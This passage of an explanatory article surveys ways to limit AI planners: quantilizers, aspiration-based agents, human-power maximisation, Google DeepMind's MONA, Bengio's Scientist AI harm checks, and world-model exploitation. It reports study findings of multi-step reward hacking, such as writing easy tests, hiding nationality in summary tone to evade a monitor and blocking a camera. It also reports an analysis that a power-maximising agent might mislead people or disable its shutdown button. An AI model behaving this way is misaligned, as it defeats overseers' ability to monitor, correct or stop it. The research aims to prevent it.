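A planner that samples action sequences could quantilize with little extra work. It would draw, say, 800 plans from ordinary behaviour in a single round, instead of using the cross-entropy method's repeated rounds, and carry out one of the best 8 at random. No plan would then be more than 100 times as likely as usual. Further rounds would break this guarantee, because they could shift the sampling towards plans that people almost never make. Carey notes that another group independently came up with quantilization in 2017 while working on planning with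 learned world models.

### What the bound assumes

The bound is useful only for harms that are rare in ordinary behaviour. The porters bump someone on 5% of trips, and dividing this by a $q$ of 1% gives a bound of 500%, which rules out nothing. The distribution also has to describe what people really do. If an engineer guesses it, or learns it from too few examples, a dangerous plan may look ordinary.

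Hidden benefits can also break the guarantee. Suppose half of the porters' routes have an unmeasured benefit worth 1,000 seconds and the other half have an equal unmeasured harm, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless on average. If the harmful half scores better, a quantilizer with $q$ = 50% takes only harmful routes. Carey proves that if the unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but the harm has a known maximum, either imitation or plain maximising has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

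Repeated choices cause another problem. Suppose an accident happens only if the cart props open a fire door and then takes a heavy load through it, and porters make each choice one time in 1,000, independently. They cause the accident one time in a million. A cart that quantilizes each choice separately, with $q$ = 1%, could make each choice one time in 10 and cause the accident one time in 100, which is 10,000 times as often as the porters do. Quantilizing over complete plans limits the increase to a factor of 100, or one time in 10,000, but the cart can then be selective only once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming that costs are independent. It also gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so planning this way is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

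Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, although its real task was to stay up and move forward. A maximising agent leaned until it fell over. In another, the agent could trap a pinball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers did better at the real task than the maximisers in all three. The pickiest quantilizer also did much better on the hopping task than an agent that imitated the human demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, so the guarantee was a poor guide to where the method would help.

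### Aiming for a range

A *satisficer* accepts any result above some threshold, including the maximum, so it may still maximise. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and colleagues have designed agents that also have an upper limit on the result. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) calls the set of acceptable results an *aspiration*. The planner has to keep the expected totals of one or more measured quantities inside this set. For the hospital cart, this could mean a probability of delivery of at least 95% and a probability of a bump of at most 1%.

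The agent has to work out what to aim for next as it acts and the world responds. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, a post from the same project, illustrates this with a shopper who can take public transport to a market that sells apples in packs of three. The shopper has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes and, if on time, can buy one or two packs. Suppose the aspiration is to bring home 2 to 3 apples on average. The agent then uses Dima and colleagues' method for ranges, as follows.

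1. It works out what taking public transport can achieve. Always buying one pack gives an average of 2/3 × 3 = 2 apples, and always buying two gives 4. The middle of the aspiration, 2.5, is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4.
2. It travels. If it arrives in time, it can buy between 3 and 6 apples, and a quarter of the way up is 3.75. It centres the old range on this number, so its new aspiration is 3.25 to 4.25.
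3. If it arrives too late, zero is the only possible result, and the range shrinks to zero.
4. At the market, it buys the second pack with a probability between 1/12 and 5/12, which keeps the average between 3.25 and 4.25.

The average over both outcomes is between 2.17 and 2.83 apples, inside the original range. A maximiser would walk to the market, which always succeeds, and buy six. The aspiration agent chose a higher target after its successful journey to make up for the journeys that fail. This procedure keeps the expected total inside the first aspiration whenever that aspiration is achievable and the world model is correct.

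An agent can meet a target on average even if every possible result is far from it. If asked to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level, it could meet this target on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the right odds. The design therefore has the agent mix moderate actions. Many plans usually satisfy an aspiration, so the agent can choose among them on other grounds. Dima and colleagues suggest staying close to a known default behaviour, or avoiding states from which the agent could make the world highly unpredictable if it malfunctioned. They advise against fully minimising such a safety metric, because it will also be imperfect, and optimising it to the extreme would bring back the original problem.

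Their algorithm covers finite environments in which no state recurs. They measured how much computation part of it needs in small random environments, but did not test whether the resulting agents do less harm. The aspiration also leaves part of the specification problem unsolved, because a cart whose only target is the right number of deliveries can still hurt someone while making them.

### Softly maximising human power

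Heitzig's later work has the agent maximise an objective again, though only softly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an agent should increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have. The agent needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one, including the mistakes they would make. Unlike the robot in an assistance game, it does not try to infer what anyone currently wants.

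For person $h$ in state $s$, let $V_h(s,g)$ be the probability of reaching goal $g$. The person's power, measured in bits, is

$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta},$$

where Heitzig and Potham set $\zeta=2$. Someone who can choose either of two goals for certain has $\log_2(1+1)=1$ bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two goals, has $\log_2(4\times 0.25)=0$ bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards the agent for making people's options reliable as well as numerous.

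The agent combines everyone's power into

$$U(s)=-\Bigl(\sum_h 2^{-W_h(s)}\Bigr)^{\eta},$$

with $\eta$ slightly above 1, which discourages large swings in power over time. The sum protects people who have little power. If two patients have 1 bit each, it equals 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the agent takes away one patient's last choice, that patient's term rises to 1, and the total exceeds 1 however much power the other one gains.

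For each action, the agent estimates $Q$, the long-term total of $U$, which is negative. It then chooses an action with probability proportional to $(-Q)^{-\beta}$. With $\beta=5$, the value used in the experiment, an action with $Q=-1$ is $2^5=32$ times as likely as one with $Q=-2$, so the agent strongly prefers the better action but doesn't always take it. Heitzig and Potham chose this soft rule partly because their measure may leave out important aspects of power, and strict maximisation could push those aspects to an extreme.

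One such agent was trained in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from a green square. The agent did not know that the person wanted to reach the square, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This is encouraging, but opening a door helps with almost any goal, so the test gives little evidence of how the agent would act when people's goals conflict.

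Heitzig and Potham also analysed simple situations on paper, and some of their results are worrying. An agent doing research for people could gain more power than they do, because some findings might be useful only to the agent. It might mislead people about how others will behave if that helped those people reach more of their goals. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help, and it might disable its pause button if it considered itself very helpful. Training could also produce a convenient but inaccurate world model that led the agent to overestimate how much power people had. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to attack the whole approach.

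A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives much of the formula from explicit principles. For instance, the principles force the logarithm and an exponent above 1 if power must add up across unrelated situations and reliable options must count for more than unreliable ones. The proof settles the form of the measure for anyone who accepts the principles, but Heitzig and Potham still describe it as a working hypothesis that an agent that ignores people's actual goals can be both safe and useful.

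### Optimising one step at a time

A planner with a short time horizon has no reason to prepare a trick that pays off later, but it also misses useful long-term plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that gets the foresight from an overseer. MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that maximise the immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA trains it to maximise only

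$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later.

The cart described earlier could spend 5 seconds padding its bumper so that the contact sensor would miss collisions. Ordinary training credits the padding with the time the cart later saves by taking route A. MONA counts only the 5 seconds lost and whatever value a nurse forecasts for the padding. If she sees no use for it, the cart does not learn to add it, even if she never realises how it would affect the sensor. Padding the bumper is an example of what Farquhar and colleagues call a *multi-step reward hack*, a strategy that needs at least two steps to work and earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want.

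The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, tested the method in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward if the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

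In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and unfavourably for an English one. Changing only the nationality made this model perform much worse, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change did not affect the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without that information.

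The third setting was a grid world where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw the box fall in. An agent trained with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward for both boxes. With a one-step horizon, the agent did not learn this trick. With noise in the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the trick.

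The overseer's forecast must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval for the loan summaries on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from them, the summaries again leaked nationality through their tone. The critic in LeCun's design also extends a short horizon with a forecast, but it learns from the costs the agent later records. If the agent had padded its bumper, it would record few collisions, and the critic could learn to favour padding.

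MONA does not prevent tricks that need only one step. In the programming test, the model could write code that checks for the expected inputs and prints the expected answers. The agent also still benefits from misleading the overseer about its current action. Designers therefore need steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but a capable enough agent may be able to do serious harm within a small step.

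### What limited planners give up

A limit can rule out good plans along with bad ones. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a brilliant move that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, rejects quantilizers and satisficers as safety measures because they weaken planning everywhere and would reduce performance too much. It is more favourable to short horizons, since an agent trained that way can still do well over short periods.

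The loss may not matter for many jobs. A hospital gains little from the best route if a good one takes only a few seconds longer. MIRI also reports Taylor's idea that a quantilizer could be cautious only in one domain, where its effects must stay small, and optimise more freely elsewhere. But unusual plans may be the reason for using an agent to search for new medicines, and a quantilizer based on what chemists ordinarily do would seldom try them.

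A company that limits its agents could lose business to a competitor that doesn't, particularly if customers can't see the harm. In the programming test, the model with ordinary training scored higher on the measured reward but did worse at the real task, so a buyer who checked only the reward would have chosen the wrong model. Limits can be profitable where buyers measure what they want. Otherwise, they probably need outside enforcement. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered too weak for its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks.

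A limited agent might also build an unlimited one. Creating a maximiser can be an excellent way to reach a threshold, so a satisficer has no reason to avoid it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely create one if people rarely do, but this depends on the distribution of ordinary actions. If engineers hand one task in ten to an optimising program and $q$ is 10%, the quantilizer could do so every time. An aspiration agent needs a separate safety criterion against delegation, because a maximiser told to hit the middle of the range would satisfy the aspiration. MONA removes the incentive only if the overseer recognises that a proposed step would create a maximiser and refuses to approve it. Even then, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a model may pursue tricks that its training never rewarded.

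Finally, someone has to set the limit. Lowering $q$ from 1% to 0.1% lets the cart choose faster routes but raises the bound on harm tenfold. For Heitzig and Potham's agent, someone must choose $\zeta$, $\eta$ and $\beta$ and decide who counts as human. With MONA, designers choose the size of a step and who approves it. These choices may be easier than listing everything that could go wrong, because a hospital can record how porters behave and decide how far a cart may depart from that. But the records will include any harm the porters routinely do, and a quantilizer can repeat it.

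## Prediction without goals

Quantilizers, aspirations and short horizons all restrain an agent that still pursues an objective. Yoshua Bengio thinks the most capable AI systems should model the world and answer questions about it, but have no goals. In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he compared such a system to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favouring any outcome.

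Bengio worries about goals that nobody chose. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he said that today's models pick up human drives such as self-preservation by imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then adds instrumental goals, because it rewards results. He considers even a 1% chance of disaster unacceptable, though he doesn't claim to know that companies' fixes will fail.

### How Scientist AI would answer a question

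Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose *Scientist AI* in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part of the system generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. They call this part a world model, though it produces competing explanations rather than a single forecast of the next state. The other part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right.

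A theory $\tau$ gets more weight if it is short and makes the observed data $D$ probable:

$$P(\tau\mid D)\ \propto\ 2^{-L(\tau)}\,P(D\mid\tau),$$

where $L(\tau)$ is its length in bits. The probability of an answer is the average of what all the theories predict, using these weights. Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the average. Ordinary training may settle on one of several theories that fit equally well. If one of two such theories predicts that an action will hurt someone, Scientist AI should report a probability in between.

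Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency needs intelligence, the means to act and a preference for some outcomes over others. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, limit its actions to giving probabilities, and have no preferences. A classifier trained only to fit its data has no preferences in this sense, unlike a chess program, which favors winning. Scientist AI would also keep no memory between queries, so it would have nowhere to store a long-term plan.

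A theory could fit the data and still contain instructions for pursuing a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because the extra instructions would make the theory longer, which would lower its weight, and any computation used for scheming would make the predictions worse. They say the problem needs more research.

Answers can also change the world. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) pointed this out about an earlier idea, an AI that only answers questions. A published forecast of a bank run might cause the run, while a reassuring forecast might prevent it, so either could come true. Bengio and colleagues would ask for the probability assuming that nobody reads the answer.

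### Checking another agent's actions

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also want to use Scientist AI to check those agents' actions. It would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks the rule, and block the action if that probability is above a threshold. This guardrail, as they call it, is a constraint applied from outside the agent.

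The result depends on how the check handles disagreement among theories. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member. Acting on the highest estimate of harm from any member is safer, but the committee should ignore members whose theories fit the evidence too badly.

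Suppose the hospital cart proposes a shortcut past the physiotherapy room, and the hospital blocks any trip with more than a 5% risk of a bump. The check uses three theories about the patients there. The second takes one more bit to state than the first, and the third takes two more bits than the first, so their starting weights are in the ratio 4:2:1. The cart then makes five trips without a bump.

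| Theory | Bump risk per trip | Starting weight | Weight after five safe trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients see the cart and step aside | 1% | 57% | 68% |
| Patients are often distracted | 4% | 29% | 29% |
| Patients are too unsteady to step aside | 30% | 14% | 3% |

The average risk is 0.68 × 1% + 0.29 × 4% + 0.03 × 30%, or about 2.7%, so a check that uses the average allows the trip. If the patients are unsteady, the risk is 30%, six times the permitted level.

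The cautious check ranks the theories from highest weight to lowest. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. With $\alpha$ = 5%, it drops the theory that patients are unsteady, uses a risk of 4% and allows the trip. With $\alpha$ = 1%, it keeps all three theories, uses a risk of 30% and blocks the trip.

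The 2024 paper proves that if the true theory has starting weight $p$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha/p$ this estimate is never below the true risk. If the patients are unsteady, $p$ is 1/7, so the guarantee is 93% with $\alpha$ = 1% but only 65% with $\alpha$ = 5%. There is no guarantee if the true theory is missing from the list.

Caution can waste time. If the shortcut takes 60 seconds, the safe route takes 90, and a bump counts as 600 seconds of delay, then the shortcut averages about 76 seconds across the theories, and blocking it loses about 14 seconds per trip. The loss could last indefinitely, because a blocked trip provides no evidence. Four more safe trips along the shortcut would push the theory that patients are unsteady below 1% and unblock the shortcut, but somebody would have to permit them, perhaps with a nurse walking alongside. The paper suggests having a mentor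 demonstrate harmless behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues tested these checks on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions up to 25 times per run. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 runs, the cautious check with a very small $\alpha$ kept explosions rare but rejected almost every action, so the agent collected little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The averaging check prevented all explosions under strict thresholds but not under looser ones. With a 10% threshold, many runs ended in an explosion even when the check used the true theory, since a 10% risk on each of 25 actions gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

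*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests giving the check a range of harm probabilities instead of a single estimate. The check would judge an action by the highest probability in the range, and could allow the action, block it, or defer the decision. The cart might then call a nurse instead of always taking the long way round.

### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and has since received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

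Its most detailed account of the design is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), which sets out a formal argument for the predictor's safety. The predictor's training data would separate facts from things people said. If a porter wrote that a corridor is empty at night, the data would record that the porter wrote it. Whether the corridor is empty would be a separate hypothesis, and the predictor would have to estimate its probability. Users could then ask about the corridor itself instead of what a person would say about it.

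Training would also never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers could not even choose between two saved versions by comparing their accuracy after release, because that could favour a version whose answers made the world more predictable. They could still add the observed outcomes to the training data for a later model.

The paper's main theorem says that

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\ \le\ C\,R .$$

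$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that $C$ is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on these two arguments.

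It also leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The paper lists requirements for converting ordinary text into the new data format but gives no finished algorithm.

LawZero has also published a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In the experiment, the models could detect and locate disturbances that researchers introduced into the models' internal activations. Developers use one of these disturbances in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. None of these publications presents a working Scientist AI.

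### LeCun's reply

At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal. The blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* quotes a post in which LeCun rejected this idea, writing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed that large language models are unsafe, but said this is because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He argued that AI systems should have goals and should be able to "do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", within safety guardrails.

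Whether a useful system needs an objective depends on what counts as one. Developers train a weather model to fit past observations, which is an objective of a kind. But Bengio is concerned with preferences about what happens in the world, and a weather model is useful without any. LeCun's case for objectives is stronger for systems that act, because a cart needs some criterion for choosing one route over another.

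LeCun and Byrnes agree that imitating people is a poor basis for safety. LeCun would replace imitation with an objective that engineers can read and change. But building a system so that it must fulfil its objective ensures at most that it pursues the objective as written, as Byrnes's agent does when it keeps people on heroin because they praise it.

### A predictor with a search attached

A world model and a measure of success are enough for planning, as LeCun said in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*. Scientist AI would supply the predictions, and a short program could supply the measure of success. The program queries Scientist AI for the probability that the cart delivers the medicines within 90 seconds on each of 200 routes, then picks the route with the highest probability. Scientist AI still has no goal, but the combined system is a planner, and Byrnes's argument about securing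 the charger applies to it.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a predictor like Scientist AI could be used to build an agent. They suggested having a second copy of Scientist AI screen questions and answers for danger, and added that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties. The safety of the proposal depends heavily on who can run the predictor without the screening, because they can still build an unchecked agent.

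Bengio now plans to build an agent this way himself. He told 80,000 Hours that the next step after the harm check is an agent that queries its predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He admitted that he could have better explained his earlier emphasis on systems without agency. This plan brings his design much closer to LeCun's, since both would combine a predictor with a safety condition and a goal that people supply. The main remaining differences are that Bengio would train the predictor differently and would use questions in ordinary language instead of LeCun's cost terms.

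The search can also exploit errors in the check. A check trained on the same data as the cart's world model might also wrongly predict no risk in the alcove. Bengio said that an agent much smarter than its check could find actions that the check wrongly passes, much as people find jailbreaks. He proposed that the predictor estimate how reliable each answer is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. This would stop the cart if the predictor detected that its data did not cover the alcove.

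### Defining the harm

The check needs a definition of harm, and researchers disagree about what it should be. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes causal accounts, on which a decision harms someone if it causes the harm, from counterfactual accounts, on which it harms them only if they would otherwise have been better off. Suppose one cart bumps a patient a second before another cart would have done the same. The first cart harmed the patient on the causal account but not on the counterfactual one, so the check could block or allow the trip depending on the definition.

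Someone must also choose what the threshold measures. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds one, and blocks the answer if the ratio is too high. Raising a patient's risk from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, but so does raising it from one in a million to two in a million. A hospital would probably care much more about the first increase, so it might need a second limit, on absolute risk.

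Part of the specification problem therefore returns, but probably in an easier form. A check on bumps requires only an estimate of the probability that the cart will hit someone, whereas a complete objective would require developers to decide how many seconds of a nurse's time a patient's sleep is worth. Staff who disagree about how to run a ward can usually agree on whether a cart hit someone. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 method doesn't require developers to write a formal safety rule, but it does need data containing information about harm, and the paper leaves producing such data to later work.

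The check can also work when there is some uncertainty about what counts as harm. In the padded bumper example, past data are consistent with defining a bump as either a hit on a patient or a signal from the sensor. While both definitions are plausible, the cautious check uses the higher of their two estimates of harm, so it can block the risky route even when the sensor would record nothing. But if the cart hits someone and the sensor records nothing, that record becomes evidence for the wrong definition.

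## Do limits hold when the world model is wrong?

Bengio's harm check, LeCun's guardrails and the constraints that Nath and colleagues impose all depend on a plan's predicted consequences. Suppose the hospital forbids any route with more than a 5% risk of bumping a patient. Route A has a true risk of 10%, but the cart's world model estimates it at 4%. The cart takes route A because it passes the check and is faster than route B. Patients then face twice the permitted risk, even though the hospital set the right limit and the cart applied it.

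A planner that considers more plans is more likely to choose one because of such an error. Suppose every variation on route A has a true risk of 10%, and the model has a 2% chance of rating any given variation below 5%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one variation wrongly passes is 2% when the planner considers one, 18% when it considers 10, and 87% when it considers 100. Similar routes tend to share errors, which slows this growth, but the cross-entropy method then draws more samples around whichever plans scored well.

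Byrnes made a similar argument about a planner that finds flaws in its own cost function, but here the cost function and the limit can both be right. Errors of perception and prediction also caused most of the breaches in Waldner and colleagues' cube experiment, though it did not vary how hard the planner searched.

### Plans that work only in the model

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often a longer search makes plans worse. An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised until a neural network misjudges it, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that a classifier confidently labels as a cat. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the world model wrongly predicts that it will reach the goal.

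The researchers tested three published latent world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, with two common planners: the cross-entropy method (CEM) and MPPI, which averages its samples with weights that favour low predicted costs. Each planner searched once per problem, and the researchers ran its current plan in a simulator after every round of the search. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM and CEM, the plan reached the goal in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the usual 30 rounds.

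The *adversarial rate* is the share of problems for which at least one round produced a plan that worked, but the final plan failed. It was between 14% and 68% for 7 of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and at most 8% for the other 6. The table shows those 7 combinations and the effect of a repair that Tian and colleagues propose.

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success of the final plan | Success with the repair |
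|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher (a jointed arm) | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube (an arm moves a cube) | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |

A candidate plan can score well because it is good or only because the model is wrong about it. In round 10 of the search on Wall, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so CEM was selecting candidates mostly on the model's errors.

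Tian and colleagues traced the errors on Wall to a fault in the released training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates and still scored normally on the standard test of prediction error. When they corrected the positions and trained the model further, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%.

The researchers could not reliably identify the bad plans from the model's own forecasts. They tried the predicted cost, the distance from the training data and several other warning scores. The best of these ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The planner had optimised each plan until its predicted ending looked like success, and on Wall all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a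 real image would be. Keeping each action within the range of the training data helped on Wall but left the adversarial rate on Cube at 16%, because the remaining plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

The repair, called a round-trip check, compares a plan with its own forecast. A small network infers the action that would have led from one predicted state to the next. If this doesn't match the planned action, the planner adds a penalty. These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many groups of five lead to the same state, so the network recovers only the sum of the five. The check adds at most 3.1% to planning time and doesn't require retraining the world model. It brought no significant gain for the six combinations that had low adversarial rates, and for one of them success fell from 67% to 52%.

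Searching for too long could still hurt the repaired planner. On Wall, its success fell from 76% after 30 rounds to 65% after 60, though on Cube it rose slightly. Frequent replanning also helps. When each search on Wall stopped after 10 rounds and the agent could plan a second time, ordinary CEM succeeded in 88% of problems, and adding the check raised that by only one percentage point.

These experiments measured missed goals and did not include a safety limit. A limit applied to the same predicted states would have relied on the same false forecasts, but how often it would have allowed a harmful plan is unknown.

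### When a model and reality rank plans differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a builder can avoid the problem altogether. It compares policies by their value $J$, the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Let $T$ be the real environment's rule for what happens next and $T'$ the learned model of it. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

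$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

In other words, $\pi$ is better in reality but $\pi'$ looks better in the model.

The paper proves that such a reversal exists whenever the agent can choose from a set containing some policy together with every small change to its probabilities. The only exceptions are when the policies rank exactly the same under the model as in reality, or when they are all equally good under one of the two. The set of all policies meets the condition on small changes, as do the sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies. Restricting the agent to policies that work well therefore does not remove the reversals.

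The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value in the model and lowers it in reality, the old and new policies form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the two values always rise and fall together, and the paper shows that the ranking of policies must then be the same in the model as in reality.

In reward hacking, the written reward and the true one rank two policies in opposite orders. The theorem also covers this case, but reward hacking differs from exploitation of a world model when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. For almost any such list, there is an imperfect reward that ties some policies the true reward ranks differently but reverses none of the true rankings. No comparable guarantee exists for world models, and the paper leaves open what conditions would provide one. Reward hacking can also occur where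 exploitation cannot. For example, one reward might give points for pressing a left button and another for pressing a right button, regardless of what happens next. These rewards rank always pressing left and always pressing right in opposite orders, but no error in a world model can change either ranking.

The theorem shows that a reversal exists. It doesn't show that the reversal is large or that a planner will find it. The paper therefore also considers reversals in which both differences in value exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the model's worst error, meaning the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible as long as the agent's effective horizon is at most

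$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

This is the *safe horizon*. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With $\gamma=0.9$, it is 10 steps.

Suppose the hospital cart earns one point for every step it keeps moving, and a corridor has two lanes. The left lane is safe, but in the right lane the cart has a 1% chance at each step of getting stuck for good. The model has the lanes swapped, so $\delta$ = 1% and the cart chooses the right lane.

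| Effective horizon | True value of the left lane | True value of the right lane | Loss from the model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 11 steps | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 |

If the hospital tolerates a loss of 1 point, the formula gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, matching the table. A model 100 times as accurate would extend that horizon to 101 steps, only about nine times as long.

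A short horizon therefore reduces the effect of the model's errors on the plan, though the cart may then fail to predict later collisions. The formula also requires the worst error over all states and actions, whereas test reports usually give an average, which can be low despite an error like the one about the alcove. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states that the agent observes fully, so they do not directly apply to a robot that relies on a camera.

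The mathematics behind the safe horizon also bounds the difference between the predicted and true total cost. If the error is 1%, the effective horizon is 10 steps, and the cost is at most 1 per step, the predicted total is off by at most 0.8. A designer who knew $\delta$ could lower a cost limit by this bound and be sure of meeting the original limit. Designers don't know $\delta$ for a learned model, but they can measure how wrong the model usually is.

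### Margins measured from past errors

*Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a safety margin. Suppose the hospital compares the predicted path with the real one on 99 trips that it did not use to train the world model. It sorts the 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest, say 30 centimetres. The error on the next trip will be at most 30 centimetres with a probability of at least 95%. This works however poor the model is, since a worse model gets a wider margin. But the next trip has to be *exchangeable* with the 99, which means roughly that it comes from the same process and could have been any one of them.

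Robust predictive control applies such margins to a whole plan. The planner computes every state the machine could reach if each prediction were wrong by up to the margin and the controller corrected for the errors it observed. These states form a tube around the predicted path, and the planner accepts the plan only if the tube stays within the limits.

Nath and colleagues combined the two methods and also kept the tube within the part of the latent space that their calibration data covered. They divided the allowed chance of failure for a whole plan among its steps, so a 5% limit over 10 steps allows 0.5% per step. They tested this approach on three simulated tasks, each with 35 random combinations of start and goal. An arm had to keep one joint within a range of angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle.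 The table gives the share of runs that broke no limit.

| Planner | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Limits without error margins (two versions) | 100% | 25–31% | 69–78% |
| Limits with error margins | 100% | 94% | 100% |

On Cube, most runs without the margins broke the limit, even though the planner enforced it in the world model. The margins prevented nearly all of these breaches and added at most about a tenth of a second per decision. Two robot arms also moved a real rope, but that experiment did not include the safety limits.

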